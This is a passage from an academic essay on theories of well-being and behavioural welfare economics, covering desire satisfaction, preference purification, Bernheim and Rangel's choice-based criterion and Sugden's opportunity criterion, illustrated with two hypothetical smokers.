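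Lin's view does use hypothetical attitudes, but they are the ordinary attitudes of someone living the life in question, with whatever ignorance that life contains. Dale Dorsey thinks subjectivism does require idealised attitudes, but that both its critics and its defenders have misunderstood the purpose of idealising, and that the usual appeal to full information is the wrong kind of idealisation.

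### A smoker with conflicting desires

A smoker who wants to quit and also wants a cigarette has two actual desires and can't satisfy both. On Heathwood's theory, which choice is better for the smoker depends on total desire satisfaction over their whole life, so we don't have to decide which desire is the real one.

If the earlier figures of 10 and 15 are the strengths of the desires that the cigarette satisfies and the illness frustrates, each measured when the smoker has the desire, then the cigarette lowers the smoker's total by 5. This is true for both the present-biased smoker and the steadily impatient one, even though nobody has corrected their beliefs or discounting and the steadily impatient smoker never wants to abstain. The factor of 0.6 does not enter the calculation because the theory counts later desires at the strength they will have later.

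An actualist could instead say that the best outcome for a person is the one they now prefer on the whole. What is good for each smoker would then depend on their discounting again, as it can on Sidgwick's definition. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) gives a separate reason to reject this. Suppose you divert a runaway trolley onto yourself to save five strangers. You prefer that outcome, but it is not the best one for you, because you would satisfy more desires if you lived. However, adding up desires in this way gives equal weight to every time in a life, which the steadily impatient smoker doesn't do. It therefore relies on the same equal concern that Sidgwick and Rawls demanded of a rational person, and that concern needs a defence here too.

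Adding up also has a problem. Parfit imagined a drug that gives you a strong desire every morning for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, and you will always have a free supply. Becoming addicted would raise your total, because each injection satisfies a strong desire, but it is hard to see how it would make your life better. Parfit suggested counting only preferences about one's life as a whole, or large parts of it. Heathwood points out that this brings back the trolley problem, since on the whole you preferred the life that ended on the track.

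Heathwood distinguishes two senses of wanting. In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they voluntarily try to get, and in the second sense, they want what they find appealing. He discusses an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling, who describes longing for a country walk but going, with a sinking heart, to comfort a depressed acquaintance instead. Gosling wanted, in the behavioural sense, to make the visit, since he chose it, but only the walk appealed to him. Heathwood thinks that only wanting in the second sense bears on welfare.

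One of Heathwood's test cases is a man quitting smoking. For a month he craves cigarettes almost constantly, but he knows that they cause cancer, and his desire not to smoke is always stronger. He would say that he never wants to repeat that month, yet judged by his choices it should have been a good one, because he got what he most wanted at every moment. Now suppose he dies at the end of the month from an unrelated aneurysm. Quitting has then made him worse off, although he did what he most wanted throughout. A full-information theorist could say that he would not have wanted to quit if he had known about the aneurysm. Heathwood prefers not to count the desire to quit because of the kind of desire it is, whether or not it rests on a mistake.

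Cravings count on this view, and Heathwood lists cigarettes among the things people can be attracted to. So each cigarette benefits the smoker to some extent, and the case for quitting rests mainly on the later desires that illness would frustrate. A smoker who is attracted to the idea of being free of the habit has a further reason to quit, since that attraction also counts. Parfit's drug adds nothing to a person's wellbeing if the morning desire is only a disposition to get the injection. I find the theory less convincing if the drug produces a real craving and then satisfies it every day, because it seems to follow that each injection is a benefit.

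Enoch's challenge also applies to theories that select among actual desires. He says Hubin, who counts only intrinsic desires, has to explain why the others don't matter, and Heathwood has to explain why behavioural desires don't. Part of Heathwood's answer is that leaving them out gives the right results in hard cases, which is the sort of reason Enoch found insufficient. Heathwood does better when he appeals to Railton's idea that a person's good must be something they could find attractive, a condition that a mere disposition to act doesn't meet.

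### Desires shrunk to fit deprivation

People who live with poverty or oppression sometimes stop wanting what they can't have. Philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive. For example, a woman whose family kept her out of school may now want only a quiet house and enough to eat. If she gets both, a theory of actual desires seems to imply that her life is going well. Many subjectivists have taken this implication as a reason to idealise preferences.

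Information alone may not help them, since she may know well what school is like and still not want it. They could ask what she would want if she had formed her desires autonomously, free from the pressures that shaped them. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that it is a mistake to use autonomy, or any other ideal condition, to erase or replace her actual desires. Lemaire also argues that the most natural version of subjectivism without idealisation can explain why her well-being should not be limited to satisfying those desires, and that adaptive preferences therefore count against idealising.

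Heathwood's discussion of unrefined tastes suggests one way to explain this. He imagines a man who likes Muzak and mashed potatoes and a twin who likes Mozart and fine food. If they want their music equally strongly, an hour of Muzak can be as good for the man as an hour of Mozart is for the twin. But the man may get bored sooner and may never want anything as strongly as the twin does, so the twin's life can be better overall. Similarly, the quiet house can be good for the woman even though an education, and the desires that came with it, would have been much better for her. We can compare the two lives without saying that her present desires are defective.

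The comparison depends on which lives are open to her. Heathwood notes that a person who will never be able to afford concerts and fine dinners is probably better off without a taste for them. By the same reasoning, a woman who cannot escape her confinement may be better off no longer wanting to. That seems right about her welfare, but it doesn't excuse the people who confined her. A harder case is a woman whose few desires are so strong, and so reliably satisfied, that no other life would give her more total desire satisfaction. Heathwood says that the lives of people with pointless or degrading desires can go well for them and still lack dignity or achievement, and he would presumably have to say the same of hers.

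## The view that mistakes can be removed from choices while tastes are kept

Adding up satisfied and frustrated desires, as Heathwood does, requires knowing what a person finds appealing over a whole life. Economists usually have only choices to work from. Traditionally they assumed that a person's choices reveal one stable ranking of options, and they judged the person's welfare by that ranking. Experiments have made this assumption hard to maintain, because choices vary with things that hardly seem to matter. In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and the median student valued the mug at $3.12. They gave other students the mug first and asked what prices they would accept for it. The median student in that group valued it at $7.12, although both groups had the same choice between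 leaving with a mug and leaving with money.

Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes. They try to reconstruct what each person would have chosen without the mistakes, and they judge welfare by the result. Hausman calls this preference purification. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes how it works before criticising it. The approach is appealing because economists can accept the psychological evidence and still seem to defer to people's own tastes. An economist who corrects a mistake appears only to help people get what they already want, unlike a parent who overrides a two-year-old's real wish for more chocolate.

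### Correcting a patient's answers

The usual procedure starts with a model of choice that includes the standard rational model as a special case. Some of the broader model's parameters describe the person's tastes, and the others describe psychological influences that the rational model leaves out. The economist estimates all the parameters from choices, sets the psychological ones to the values that reduce the broader model to the rational one, and judges welfare by the remaining tastes.

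In 2001 the economists Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed removing mistakes from patients' choices while keeping their tastes. Suppose a physician has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments with different chances of success, but the answers conflict with expected utility theory, in which a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The economists consider this theory the right standard for decisions under uncertainty. Ideally someone would have asked the patient to reconsider those answers, but it is now too late.

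They therefore fit the answers with cumulative prospect theory, a descriptive model that Amos Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992. In this model, a person turns each probability into a decision weight, which may be higher or lower, and gives losses more weight than equal gains. The economist estimates these distortions along with the patient's values, then removes the distortions so that every probability counts at face value and losses count the same as gains. The physician then uses the corrected model to choose.

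Suppose the patient said that living with a chronic condition would be as good as an operation with a 90 per cent chance of full health and a 10 per cent chance of death. If full health is worth 1 and death 0, life with the condition is worth 0.9 under expected utility theory. But suppose the patient's other answers imply that they give a 90 per cent chance a weight of only 0.7. Then, leaving loss aversion aside, life with the condition is worth 0.7 to them, and the physician should operate whenever the chance of success is above 70 per cent. If the chance were 80 per cent, the physician would operate even though the patient's own answer implied that they would refuse.

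Other economists correct for different mistakes. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin infer what a person believes from the bets they accept, compare those beliefs with the actual frequencies, and work out what the person would have chosen with correct beliefs. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer assume that shoppers give too much weight to the product features that stand out from the alternatives, and try to recover the weights shoppers would otherwise give.

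### The two smokers with β set to 1

Economists can treat impatience in the same way, because the β-δ formula reduces to exponential discounting when β is 1. Those who adopt O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run perspective set β to 1 and leave δ unchanged, in effect classifying β as a mistake and δ as a taste.

By this standard, the present-biased smoker in the earlier example should abstain and the steadily impatient one should smoke. A rule that kept both from having the cigarette would make the first smoker better off by 5 units (15 of harm less 10 of pleasure) and leave the second worse off by 1 (10 of pleasure less 9 of discounted harm). The economist judges the two identical acts differently because, one period earlier, only the present-biased smoker preferred to abstain.

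The earlier preference shows that this smoker changes their mind, but not which of the two preferences is the mistake. An economist could make the smoker equally consistent by setting β to 1 and δ to 0.6. The smoker would then have the same preferences as the steadily impatient smoker, and the plan to abstain would be the mistake. Consistency alone gives no reason to prefer one correction to the other.

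### A rational agent inside a psychological shell

Infante and colleagues object that purification makes sense only if people have consistent preferences for the mistakes to distort. Sunstein and Thaler's ideal preferences, for example, give a usable standard of welfare only if choices would stop depending on irrelevant circumstances once people had perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. Sunstein and Thaler assume this without defending it.

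According to Infante and colleagues, economists who purify preferences picture a person as an inner rational agent inside a psychological shell. The agent reasons perfectly, but the shell gives it poor information, makes mistakes in its calculations and fails to carry out its decisions. Purifying someone's preferences means working out what the agent would have decided if the shell had worked properly. Infante and colleagues find the same picture in Hausman's work with Brynn Welch on nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented. Hausman and Welch worry that nudges, unlike rational persuasion, reduce people's control over their own evaluations. But people's evaluations are always subject to psychological influences, so the "individual" who loses control seems to be someone who responds only to reasons.

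Purifiers assume that everyone can form judgements that don't vary with context, provided they reason without error. No economist believes that there is literally a second person inside, but Infante and colleagues find no psychological support even for the assumed capacity. Kahneman pointed out in 1996 that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do. To explain why a prominent display sells a product, it is enough to know which features the display draws attention to and how attention affects the weight buyers give them, and calling one pattern of attention correct adds nothing to the explanation.

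Some psychologists divide thinking into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, reflective System 2. There is no obvious reason to expect System 2 to produce a complete and consistent ranking on its own, as the inner agent is supposed to. System 1 evolved earlier, and System 2 may have developed mainly to help when System 1 gets into difficulty. Infante and colleagues concede that a two-system model may reasonably describe drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. This exception is important here because many smokers do the same.

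They also ask where the error is in the answers that Bleichrodt and his co-authors correct. A patient who gives a 90 per cent chance a weight of 0.7 would still say that the chance was 90 per cent. The patient did not miscalculate expected utility either, since they were probably not trying to calculate it. They only chose as if they had miscalculated. The same is true of people whose choices fit the Allais paradox, a pattern that conflicts with expected utility theory. Similarly, the present-biased smoker need not believe that the harm from the illness is 9 units instead of 15.

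### SuperReasoner in the cafeteria

Infante and colleagues then imagine someone with no reasoning flaws. They start with Joe, an ordinary customer in the cafeteria from Sunstein and Thaler's example. Joe takes either cream cake or fruit, whichever is more prominent on the counter, and would pay a little extra to get it. The cafeteria's director wants to arrange the counter to suit Joe's true preferences, so she needs to know what he would choose if he reasoned perfectly.

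SuperReasoner is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, the memory of a supercomputer, every published piece of information and Gandhi's self-control. He is otherwise the same as Joe, including in how he feels about food. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If there were a formula for turning these facts into one correct choice, he could apply it, but neither behavioural economists nor theorists of rational choice have shown that there is one. Suppose his reasons don't determine which food he should choose. He still feels drawn to whichever is at the front. His self-control would let him resist if he had concluded that the other was better, but he hasn't. Following the inclination breaks no principle of sound reasoning, so he can choose as Joe does.

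Hausman defines a preference as a ranking that takes account of everything the person considers relevant. If position is irrelevant, SuperReasoner can't prefer cake only when it is at the front. But he can have no preference between cake and fruit, in which case his choice varies with position even though no preference does. (The economist Michael Bacharach's work suggests a further possibility. Joe may see his options as "the cake at the front" and "the apple at the back", so that only a theorist who describes them differently would find him inconsistent.)

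A purifier could insist that a fully rational person must rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner would then have to make up a preference, perhaps arbitrarily. The director might be unable to find out which one, and it would hardly be a preference that Joe already had.

The argument holds only if SuperReasoner's reasons leave the choice open. For some people and some choices, those reasons may settle it, so the argument shows only that economists can't take purified preferences for granted. A smoker with SuperReasoner's powers might well conclude that the illness outweighs the pleasure. But the smoker would first have to decide how much later harm should count, and self-control only helps people stick to a conclusion they have already reached.

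### Cake, fruit and regret

In a published comment, Hausman denies that purification needs an inner rational agent. He describes a version of Joe who generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these facts are enough to show that Joe would prefer fruit, because health and appearance matter more to him than sweets do. He rejects Bleichrodt's method as question-begging, so he defends judgements about particular cases, not a general formula.

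Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, reply by adding detail to the example. Their Joe cares about health and appearance, but he also cares about small pleasures and thinks that people can stick too rigidly to their resolutions. When he is hungry and looking at the cake, these considerations favour cake. When he stands in front of a mirror and thinks about his waistline, they favour fruit, and he regrets the cake. But if he had brought too little money for cake and had to eat the cheaper fruit, he would have regretted that in the cafeteria. If we asked Joe which situation best represents his true self, his answer might also depend on where he was at the time.

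Hausman also suggests experiments that present the options without bias, but it is hard to tell which experiments do that. People sometimes choose one option over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected, and neither choosing nor pricing is obviously the biased method.

The reply is convincing about a Joe who sometimes regrets one choice and sometimes the other, but Hausman's Joe isn't like that, and neither is a smoker who regrets smoking nearly every day and has never regretted going without. Such a smoker's regrets are evidence about what they want. Infante and colleagues would say that we can call the cigarette a mistake only if we also assume the smoker has a latent ability to weigh everything correctly. This seems too strong, since we can often see that someone's attitudes conflict without knowing how, or whether, they could have resolved the conflict by reasoning.

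### Coherence without an inner agent

The philosopher Lukas Beck builds an account of purification on this idea. He defines purified preferences as those a person would have if their attitudes met the coherence requirements of rationality and were otherwise as close as possible to their actual attitudes. For instance, if Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and believes that the choice is up to him, he must also intend to choose fruit. If he intends to have cake instead, at least one of these attitudes has to change. The account doesn't require an inner agent, because it doesn't matter whether Joe could have made the change by sound reasoning or only with help from a friend.

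Since these preferences are hypothetical, Beck has to explain why they matter to the actual Joe. Drawing on Hausman and McPherson's evidential account, Beck answers that even hypothetical preferences can be good evidence about what would benefit Joe.

A harder problem is that Joe could also become coherent by giving up his intention to stay healthy, which is no bigger a change than giving up the cake. Beck would choose between these changes using other evidence, such as the common view that health is generally good for people. That is a sensible way to judge Joe's welfare, but it no longer relies on his attitudes alone.

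The requirement in Joe's case applies to attitudes he has at the same time, so it may not fault a present-biased smoker. A smoker who lights up while still intending to abstain is incoherent in much the same way as Joe, but one who has changed their mind by then may be coherent at every moment. To fault that smoker, we would need a requirement to keep the same preference as the cigarette gets closer, and they could also satisfy it by planning to smoke all along.

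*The precision fallacy* (Thoma 2026) generalises the problem. Thoma accepts, for the sake of argument, that rational people have complete and consistent preferences, and agrees that actual people need not already have them. But that doesn't mean there is a fact about which consistent preferences a particular person should have. Suppose someone looking for a flat wants space, a short commute and nature nearby, but has no settled view of how to trade these off. After an annoying journey they prefer a small flat near work, and after seeing pictures of the countryside they prefer a large one further out. Rationality may require them to settle on one ranking, but until they do, neither rationality nor their own wishes determine which, and their welfare is to that extent indeterminate.

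Thoma argues that economists who choose a ranking for such a person tend to bring in their own values. Advocates of nudging presume that people really prefer the healthier snack, and Bleichrodt and his colleagues' method imposes a neutral attitude to risk. The patient with the chronic condition may simply have disliked gambling with their life.

### Informed rather than ideal preferences

Fumagalli abandons the ideal version of the preference-satisfaction theory as untenable but defends the informed version against the same objection. Like Beck, Fumagalli thinks that a preference can be well informed and consistent whatever psychological process produced it. Satisfying such preferences also tends to leave people better off. Someone with inconsistent preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, might pay for one swap after another and end up with the option they started with. In experiments,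 people are often willing to revise such choices once they notice the inconsistency, so the demand for consistency doesn't come only from economists.

Economists can also look for mistakes without assuming a hidden ranking. They can ask factual questions to check whether people understood their options, or track eye movements to see whether people looked at every option. When choices still conflict, Fumagalli would settle for a range of values. In the mug experiment, that range might be $3.12 to $7.12 for a typical student. Fumagalli admits that economists may be unable to reconstruct informed preferences when inconsistencies are widespread, but thinks inconsistencies are rarely that common.

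This answers the objection that purification requires an inner agent, but it concedes much of the point that SuperReasoner illustrates. If someone with unlimited powers can lack a context-independent ranking of cake and fruit, so can someone who is merely careful and well informed. Accepting a range means accepting that there may be no single purified preference to find.

### Four axioms that cannot all hold

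*Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2022) sets out the conflict with four axioms. It defines a context as any circumstance that affects a choice but that the economist considers irrelevant to welfare. The time of choosing can be one such circumstance.

- **Normative individualism:** an option can be better for a person than another only if they would choose it over the other in at least one context, and it must be better if they would choose it in every context.
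- **Choice context-independence:** the person makes the same choices in every context.
- **Normative context-independence:** what is better for the person is the same in every context.
- **Consumer sovereignty:** in each context, what is better for the person is what they choose there.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) point out in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices* that the first two axioms imply the other two. If someone always chooses cake over fruit, then under normative individualism cake is better for them in every context, as the last two axioms require. Standard welfare economists can therefore accept all four.

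Behavioural economists reject choice context-independence because there is evidence that the way options are described affects what people choose. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, 72 per cent of subjects preferred a programme that would save 200 out of 600 people for certain to a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. Only 22 per cent of another group preferred the same programme when it was described as one in which 400 people would die. If one person's choices switch in this way, consumer sovereignty implies that a different programme is better under each description, which normative context-independence rules out.

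Purifiers give up consumer sovereignty because they want a single ranking behind a person's varying choices. Sugden prefers to respect what people choose in whatever context, so he gives up normative context-independence. Economists who measure welfare by how people feel, as Kahneman has proposed, give up normative individualism, since an option could make someone feel better even if they would never choose it.

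Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that when behaviour depends on context, purifiers have only a limited justification for assuming that true preferences do not depend on it. They call this an impossibility result, but they conclude only that it "might be impossible" to find a general strategy for inferring true preferences from incoherent choices. Purification could still work in particular cases.

The axioms also apply differently to the two smokers. The steadily impatient smoker prefers the cigarette both in advance and when it is in hand. If those are the only contexts, normative individualism implies that smoking is better for that smoker, and an economist who corrected the smoker's δ would violate the axiom. The present-biased smoker's preference changes between the two contexts, so normative individualism does not determine which option is better. Normative context-independence requires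 the same option to be better in both contexts, but does not determine which one.

### Correcting less

A more modest kind of purification avoids these objections by correcting only the mistakes that economists can identify without assuming a consistent underlying ranking. Infante and colleagues accept one such case, in which energy companies sell the same product at different prices and households faced with complicated tariffs fail to pick the cheapest. Calling this a mistake requires only the assumption that people would rather pay less for the same thing. After correcting such mistakes, economists can leave a person's ranking incomplete wherever the remaining choices conflict. Thoma exempts approaches that allow such gaps, including Bernheim and Rangel's, from the charge of false precision.

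But when a decision can't wait, Infante and colleagues would let the physician use Bleichrodt's method as a way of making untidy data fit a workable model. Economists who study where unemployed people live do something similar when they assign one home to a person with two addresses, without claiming to have discovered where that person really lives. The physician could operate on this basis, but couldn't claim that the patient had really wanted the operation.

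On this modest version, economists can correct either smoker's false beliefs about the illness, but the steadily impatient smoker's δ is not a mistake. Setting the present-biased smoker's β to 1 requires the further judgement that a plan made in advance has more authority than a choice made with the cigarette in hand. Persistent regret, or flushing a packet down the toilet, could support that judgement about a particular smoker, but an estimate of β below 1 would not be enough on its own.

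## The view that welfare can be judged without finding true preferences

An economist can't tell from the present-biased smoker's conflicting choices which one is the mistake, so they could stop looking for a true preference behind those choices. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, judge welfare only by the comparisons on which a person's choices agree. Robert Sugden goes further in *The Community of Advantage* (2018) and judges institutions by the opportunities they give people, regardless of how people use them.

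### Counting only what choices agree on

Bernheim and Rangel describe each decision as a generalised choice situation, which consists of a set of options and an ancillary condition. An ancillary condition, which Lecouteux and Mitrouchev call a context, is something that can affect the choice but that the economist considers irrelevant to welfare, such as how a menu presents the dishes, which option is the default, or when the person decides. Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein independently developed a similar notation in "(A, f): Choice with Frames" (2008), where A is the set of options and f is the frame, their word for an ancillary condition.

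Bernheim and Rangel count option x as better for a person than option y if the person unambiguously chooses x over y. This means that the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever else is on offer and under every ancillary condition. If the person sometimes chooses x over y and sometimes y over x, neither option counts as better, so the ranking can be incomplete.

So smoking is better for the steadily impatient smoker, who chooses it at both times, and neither option is better for the present-biased smoker. That doesn't make the two options equally good for the present-biased smoker. If they were, making the illness slightly worse would make abstaining better. But raising the harm from 15 units to 16 changes neither of this smoker's choices, so neither option is better even then. Abstaining becomes better only when the harm exceeds 16.7 units, at which point the smoker would abstain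 even with the cigarette in hand.

An incomplete ranking still allows some measurement. Economists usually measure the effect of a change by the payment that would make up for it, and Bernheim and Rangel extend this method to give two figures. Suppose a rule removes the cigarette. With the cigarette in hand, either smoker would want 1 unit of other pleasure that day as compensation. In advance, the steadily impatient smoker would still want 1 unit, but the present-biased smoker would give up as much as 5 to have the rule. The rule's effect is therefore a loss of 1 for the steadily impatient smoker, and between a loss of 1 and a gain of 5 for the present-biased smoker. An economist who sets β to 1 picks the gain of 5.

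All this assumes that the time of choosing is an ancillary condition. If a cigarette planned in advance and a cigarette chosen on the day were instead treated as different things, the present-biased smoker would be consistent. Bernheim and Rangel reply that the analysis is meant to guide someone who decides on another person's behalf. A car is red whoever chooses it, so a planner can ask which colour the person would pick. But if "chosen by the smoker on the day" were part of what the smoker gets, a planner could never provide it, so the smoker's choices could not guide the planner.

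Although the ranking can leave some pairs of options unranked, it can't contain a cycle. Suppose that someone offered two desserts at a time picks cake over fruit, fruit over ice cream, and ice cream over cake. Salant and Rubinstein's version of the ranking uses only choices between pairs, so it would contain this cycle. Bernheim and Rangel also use the person's choice from all three. If the person picks cake, they have chosen it when ice cream was available, so ice cream is not unambiguously chosen over cake. Any other cycle breaks in the same way, because the person must pick something when offered all the options in the cycle, and none of the others can then rank above it. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other ranking that never overrules a choice makes fewer comparisons than theirs.

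### Leaving out misinformed choices

So far every choice counts, even one based on a misunderstanding. Bernheim and Rangel let economists leave such choices out, and Bernheim explains how to identify them in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016). In one example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both, but she wrongly remembers bananas in the yellow box, so she picks it. Bernheim calls this a mistake if she would pick the red box once she remembered correctly. If she also prefers pears to apples, she has misunderstood her options but made the right choice by luck.

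This definition doesn't mention true preferences, and Bernheim doubts that people have any. On his view, people weigh the many aspects of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and they may weigh them differently the next time. A conflict between two choices therefore doesn't show that either is a mistake, and neither does regret. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she wishes she had picked the red one, she may just see things differently now, but if she says she had forgotten about the pears, we have evidence of a misunderstanding. By this test, a smoker's daily regret would not be enough to discount the choice to smoke. A mistaken belief that filters remove the risk could be enough, if the smoker would abstain without that belief.

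Sandro Ambuehl, Bernheim and Annamaria Lusardi applied the idea to financial education in 2015. Suppose we ask people to value a $10 investment that earns 6 per cent a day, compounded, for 15 days, and also a plain promise of $24 in 15 days. Apart from rounding, these are the same asset. But someone who doesn't understand compounding might add 60 cents a day and expect the investment to pay only $19. If they value the investment less than the promise, and also fail a test on compound interest, economists can ignore that valuation and use the other as the measure of what the asset is worth to them. The researchers found that teaching people about compound interest improved their understanding but did not, overall, bring their valuations of the investment closer to their valuations of the promise. People changed their valuations in response to the motivational parts of the lesson, whether or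 not the change was an improvement for them.

Bernheim holds other economists to the same burden of proof. Shoppers buy less when price tags include sales tax than when it is added at the till, and Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft treated purchases made when the tag left out the tax as mistaken. But their survey found that shoppers knew about the tax. Bernheim points out that tags that included the tax may have changed what shoppers cared about at that moment, for instance by making them think about handing money to the government.

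One objection is that leaving choices out brings correction back in. It does, and Fumagalli cites Bernheim's work as an example of an informed-preference theory. But the correction is usually more modest than purification. The economist sets aside one of a person's choices in favour of another that the same person makes with a better understanding, and does not have to make the remaining choices consistent. (The exception is people whose choices are nearly all suspect, such as those with dementia. For them, Bernheim and Rangel would substitute the choices of similar people.)

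How modest it is depends on what counts as a misunderstanding. Bernheim and Rangel include failures of attention and wrong forecasts of consequences. Suppose a smoker can recite the risks of lung disease but has never pictured what it would be like. If this is a misunderstanding, an economist can discount the choice to smoke, and Sidgwick's requirement of adequate imagination has returned. If it isn't, both of the present-biased smoker's choices stand. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, make a related complaint. They think the approach lacks a clear theory of error, so that it is hard to tell whether someone who drinks alcohol despite the medical evidence is making a mistake. (For addictive drugs, Bernheim and Rangel discount choices made near drug-related cues, relying on their 2004 model of addiction. Bernheim denies that this argument covers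 other reversals of preference over time.)

### How little the remaining choices may rank

A more serious objection is that the choices not excluded may rank very few of the options. Bernheim and Rangel show that their criterion approaches the standard one as a person's inconsistencies shrink. But with present bias, small inconsistencies can build up over a long series of decisions.

Someone with a β of 0.95 and no steady discounting, where each period is a day, expects 100 units of pleasure the day after tomorrow. Tomorrow they will have the chance to take 95.1 units instead, and they will accept, because by then the 100 will be worth only 95 to them. Today they can take 91 units instead. They would rather wait for the 100, but they foresee that they will settle for the 95.1, which is worth only 90.3 to them today, so they take the 91. Because they have chosen 91 units with 100 available,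 waiting for the 100 is not unambiguously better.

Each extra day of waiting allows another step like this. If all such sequences of decisions count, a later reward is better than an immediate one only if it is still larger after discounting by β × δ for every period of delay. In this example, a reward a month away has to be nearly five times as large as one today, and a reward a year away more than 100 million times as large. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their criterion may then be useful for judging short-term procrastination but not saving for retirement. The same limit may apply to smoking, since its harms can be just as distant.

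Bernheim and Rangel don't think we can close the gap by asking the smoker which choice should count. A smoker who foresees the reversal would pick the one made in advance, and would pay to have it enforced. But some people trust decisions made in advance because temptation is absent, while others distrust them because they think we appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is near. The smoker can ask for enforcement only in advance, so the request can't show which group is right. The request is also one more choice, and adding choices never lets the criterion rank one option above another where it couldn't before.

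Counting how often the smoker makes each choice doesn't help either. The smoker prefers to abstain at every moment before the cigarette is available, but may have a cigarette in hand twenty times a day. Bernheim and Rangel have more success when they count only decisions that a person makes all at once. In an ordinary lifetime spending problem, the best plan is then the one the person favours at the start. But the smoker can decide about a single cigarette all at once either in advance or on the day, so this rule doesn't settle which decision should count.

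Bernheim thinks it is more honest to accept such gaps than to assume that the patient choice is the true one. People tend to regret having worked too hard, not too little, and he wonders whether economists who set β to 1 are successful workaholics who think everyone else should be like them. This is a fair reason not to invent a ranking, but accepting the gaps helps a government that has to decide about cigarettes only by showing which further assumption it needs to make.

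### Valuing opportunities

Sugden avoids this difficulty by assessing people's opportunities instead. His opportunity criterion, which he also defended in a 2004 article, is that, other things being equal, it is in people's interest to have more options rather than fewer. To apply it, we don't need to know which option someone will take, or whether they would take the same one tomorrow. Sugden also looks for rules that each person would have reason to accept, rather than advising a planner on how to make people better off. His main example is the market. A cafeteria that sells both cake and fruit gives Joe the opportunity to have whichever he wants, even if what he wants depends on which is at the front of the counter.

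Bernheim and Rangel also prove a result in favour of markets. If all choices count and firms maximise profits, no feasible change from a competitive equilibrium would be better for everyone, however inconsistent consumers are. But the result is weaker than it sounds, because few changes count as better for someone whose choices conflict. Sugden's case for markets doesn't depend on how few changes count as better, since he values the options themselves.

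Sugden thinks people should take responsibility for changes over time in what they want. In the 2004 article he describes a responsible person as someone who treats their past, present and future actions as their own, whether or not they now approve of them. A smoker who plans to abstain would then regard smoking tomorrow as their own decision, not as the work of a weaker self whom somebody should restrain. On this view, being able to buy cigarettes is in both smokers' interest, whatever their discount factors.

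### A smoker who asks for restrictions

Suppose the present-biased smoker asks the local shops or the government to prevent the smoker from buying cigarettes tomorrow. The smoker can already abstain by not buying any, so the restriction only removes a possible outcome. By Sugden's criterion, it is therefore against the smoker's interest, even though the smoker would give up as much as 3 units of pleasure today to have it.

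This is hard to accept, because people seem to value such restrictions for good reasons. Bernheim imagines a dieter who gets irritated when he has to turn down tempting dishes, and who might enjoy a salad more if the menu offered nothing fattening. Likewise, even a smoker who always refuses cigarettes could be better off where nobody sells them, if refusing is a strain. Counting every extra option as a benefit ignores the strain of resisting temptation. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev add that the opportunity approach cannot deal with people who admit they cannot control themselves. They also think the approach makes it hard to distinguish a baker who displays her nicest desserts from a supermarket that uses scent to change shoppers' moods.

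Sugden thinks that people want restrictions of this kind less often than behavioural economists suppose. The same smoker, with the cigarette in reach, would also pay up to 1 unit to escape the restriction, so anyone who enforces it sides with the earlier self against the later one. The request is evidence that the smoker sees a drawback in having the option, but it doesn't show that the restriction would be better for them overall. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion doesn't imply that it would be better either.

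Even so, the case for replacing welfare with opportunity is weaker than the case against inner rational agents. Thoma (2021), in *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics*, argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework withstands Sugden's criticism if welfare economists aim to defer to people's own views about what is good for them, which may leave some comparisons open. If so, Sugden's objections to hidden preferences are no reason to stop measuring welfare. Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, also answers Sugden's criticisms and identifies limitations of the opportunity approach. Sugden's criterion is more convincing as a standard for rules shared by people with different and changing wants than as an account of what is good for one smoker.

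Lecouteux and Mitrouchev find no consensus among economists on how to infer welfare from inconsistent choices. They propose a principle of consumer autonomy, which allows an economist to defer to a choice only if the person knows about and accepts every irrelevant influence on it. A voter fails this test if they don't realise that a candidate's artificially boosted visibility on social media has affected their vote. A naive present-biased smoker also fails, because they don't know that having the cigarette in hand will change their mind. A sophisticated smoker knows this, but may reject the influence in advance and accept it once the cigarette is in hand.

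## Which corrections remove a bias and which replace a taste

Most of the views described so far need a way to distinguish corrections that remove a bias from those that replace the person's taste with someone else's. They agree almost completely about corrections to false beliefs but hardly at all about corrections to attitudes to risk.

### From false beliefs to attitudes to risk

Suppose a woman with a nut allergy buys a slice of cake without knowing that it contains almonds. Full-information theorists think the cake is bad for her because she wouldn't want it if she knew. Economists who purify preferences would correct her belief, and Bernheim would set the choice aside because she misunderstood her options. Heathwood also concludes that the cake is bad for her, but without correcting anything, since the allergic reaction would frustrate many of her other desires. Sugden's opportunity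 criterion doesn't need the correction, but only because it isn't used to judge which option benefits her.

People can also have the right facts and draw the wrong conclusion, like the households that miss the cheapest energy tariff. Infante and colleagues would correct this mistake, and so would anyone who would correct the woman's belief. Tariffs can be ranked by price, whatever the household thinks of them, but no similar measure ranks a mug against a sum of money, or an apple against a chocolate bar.

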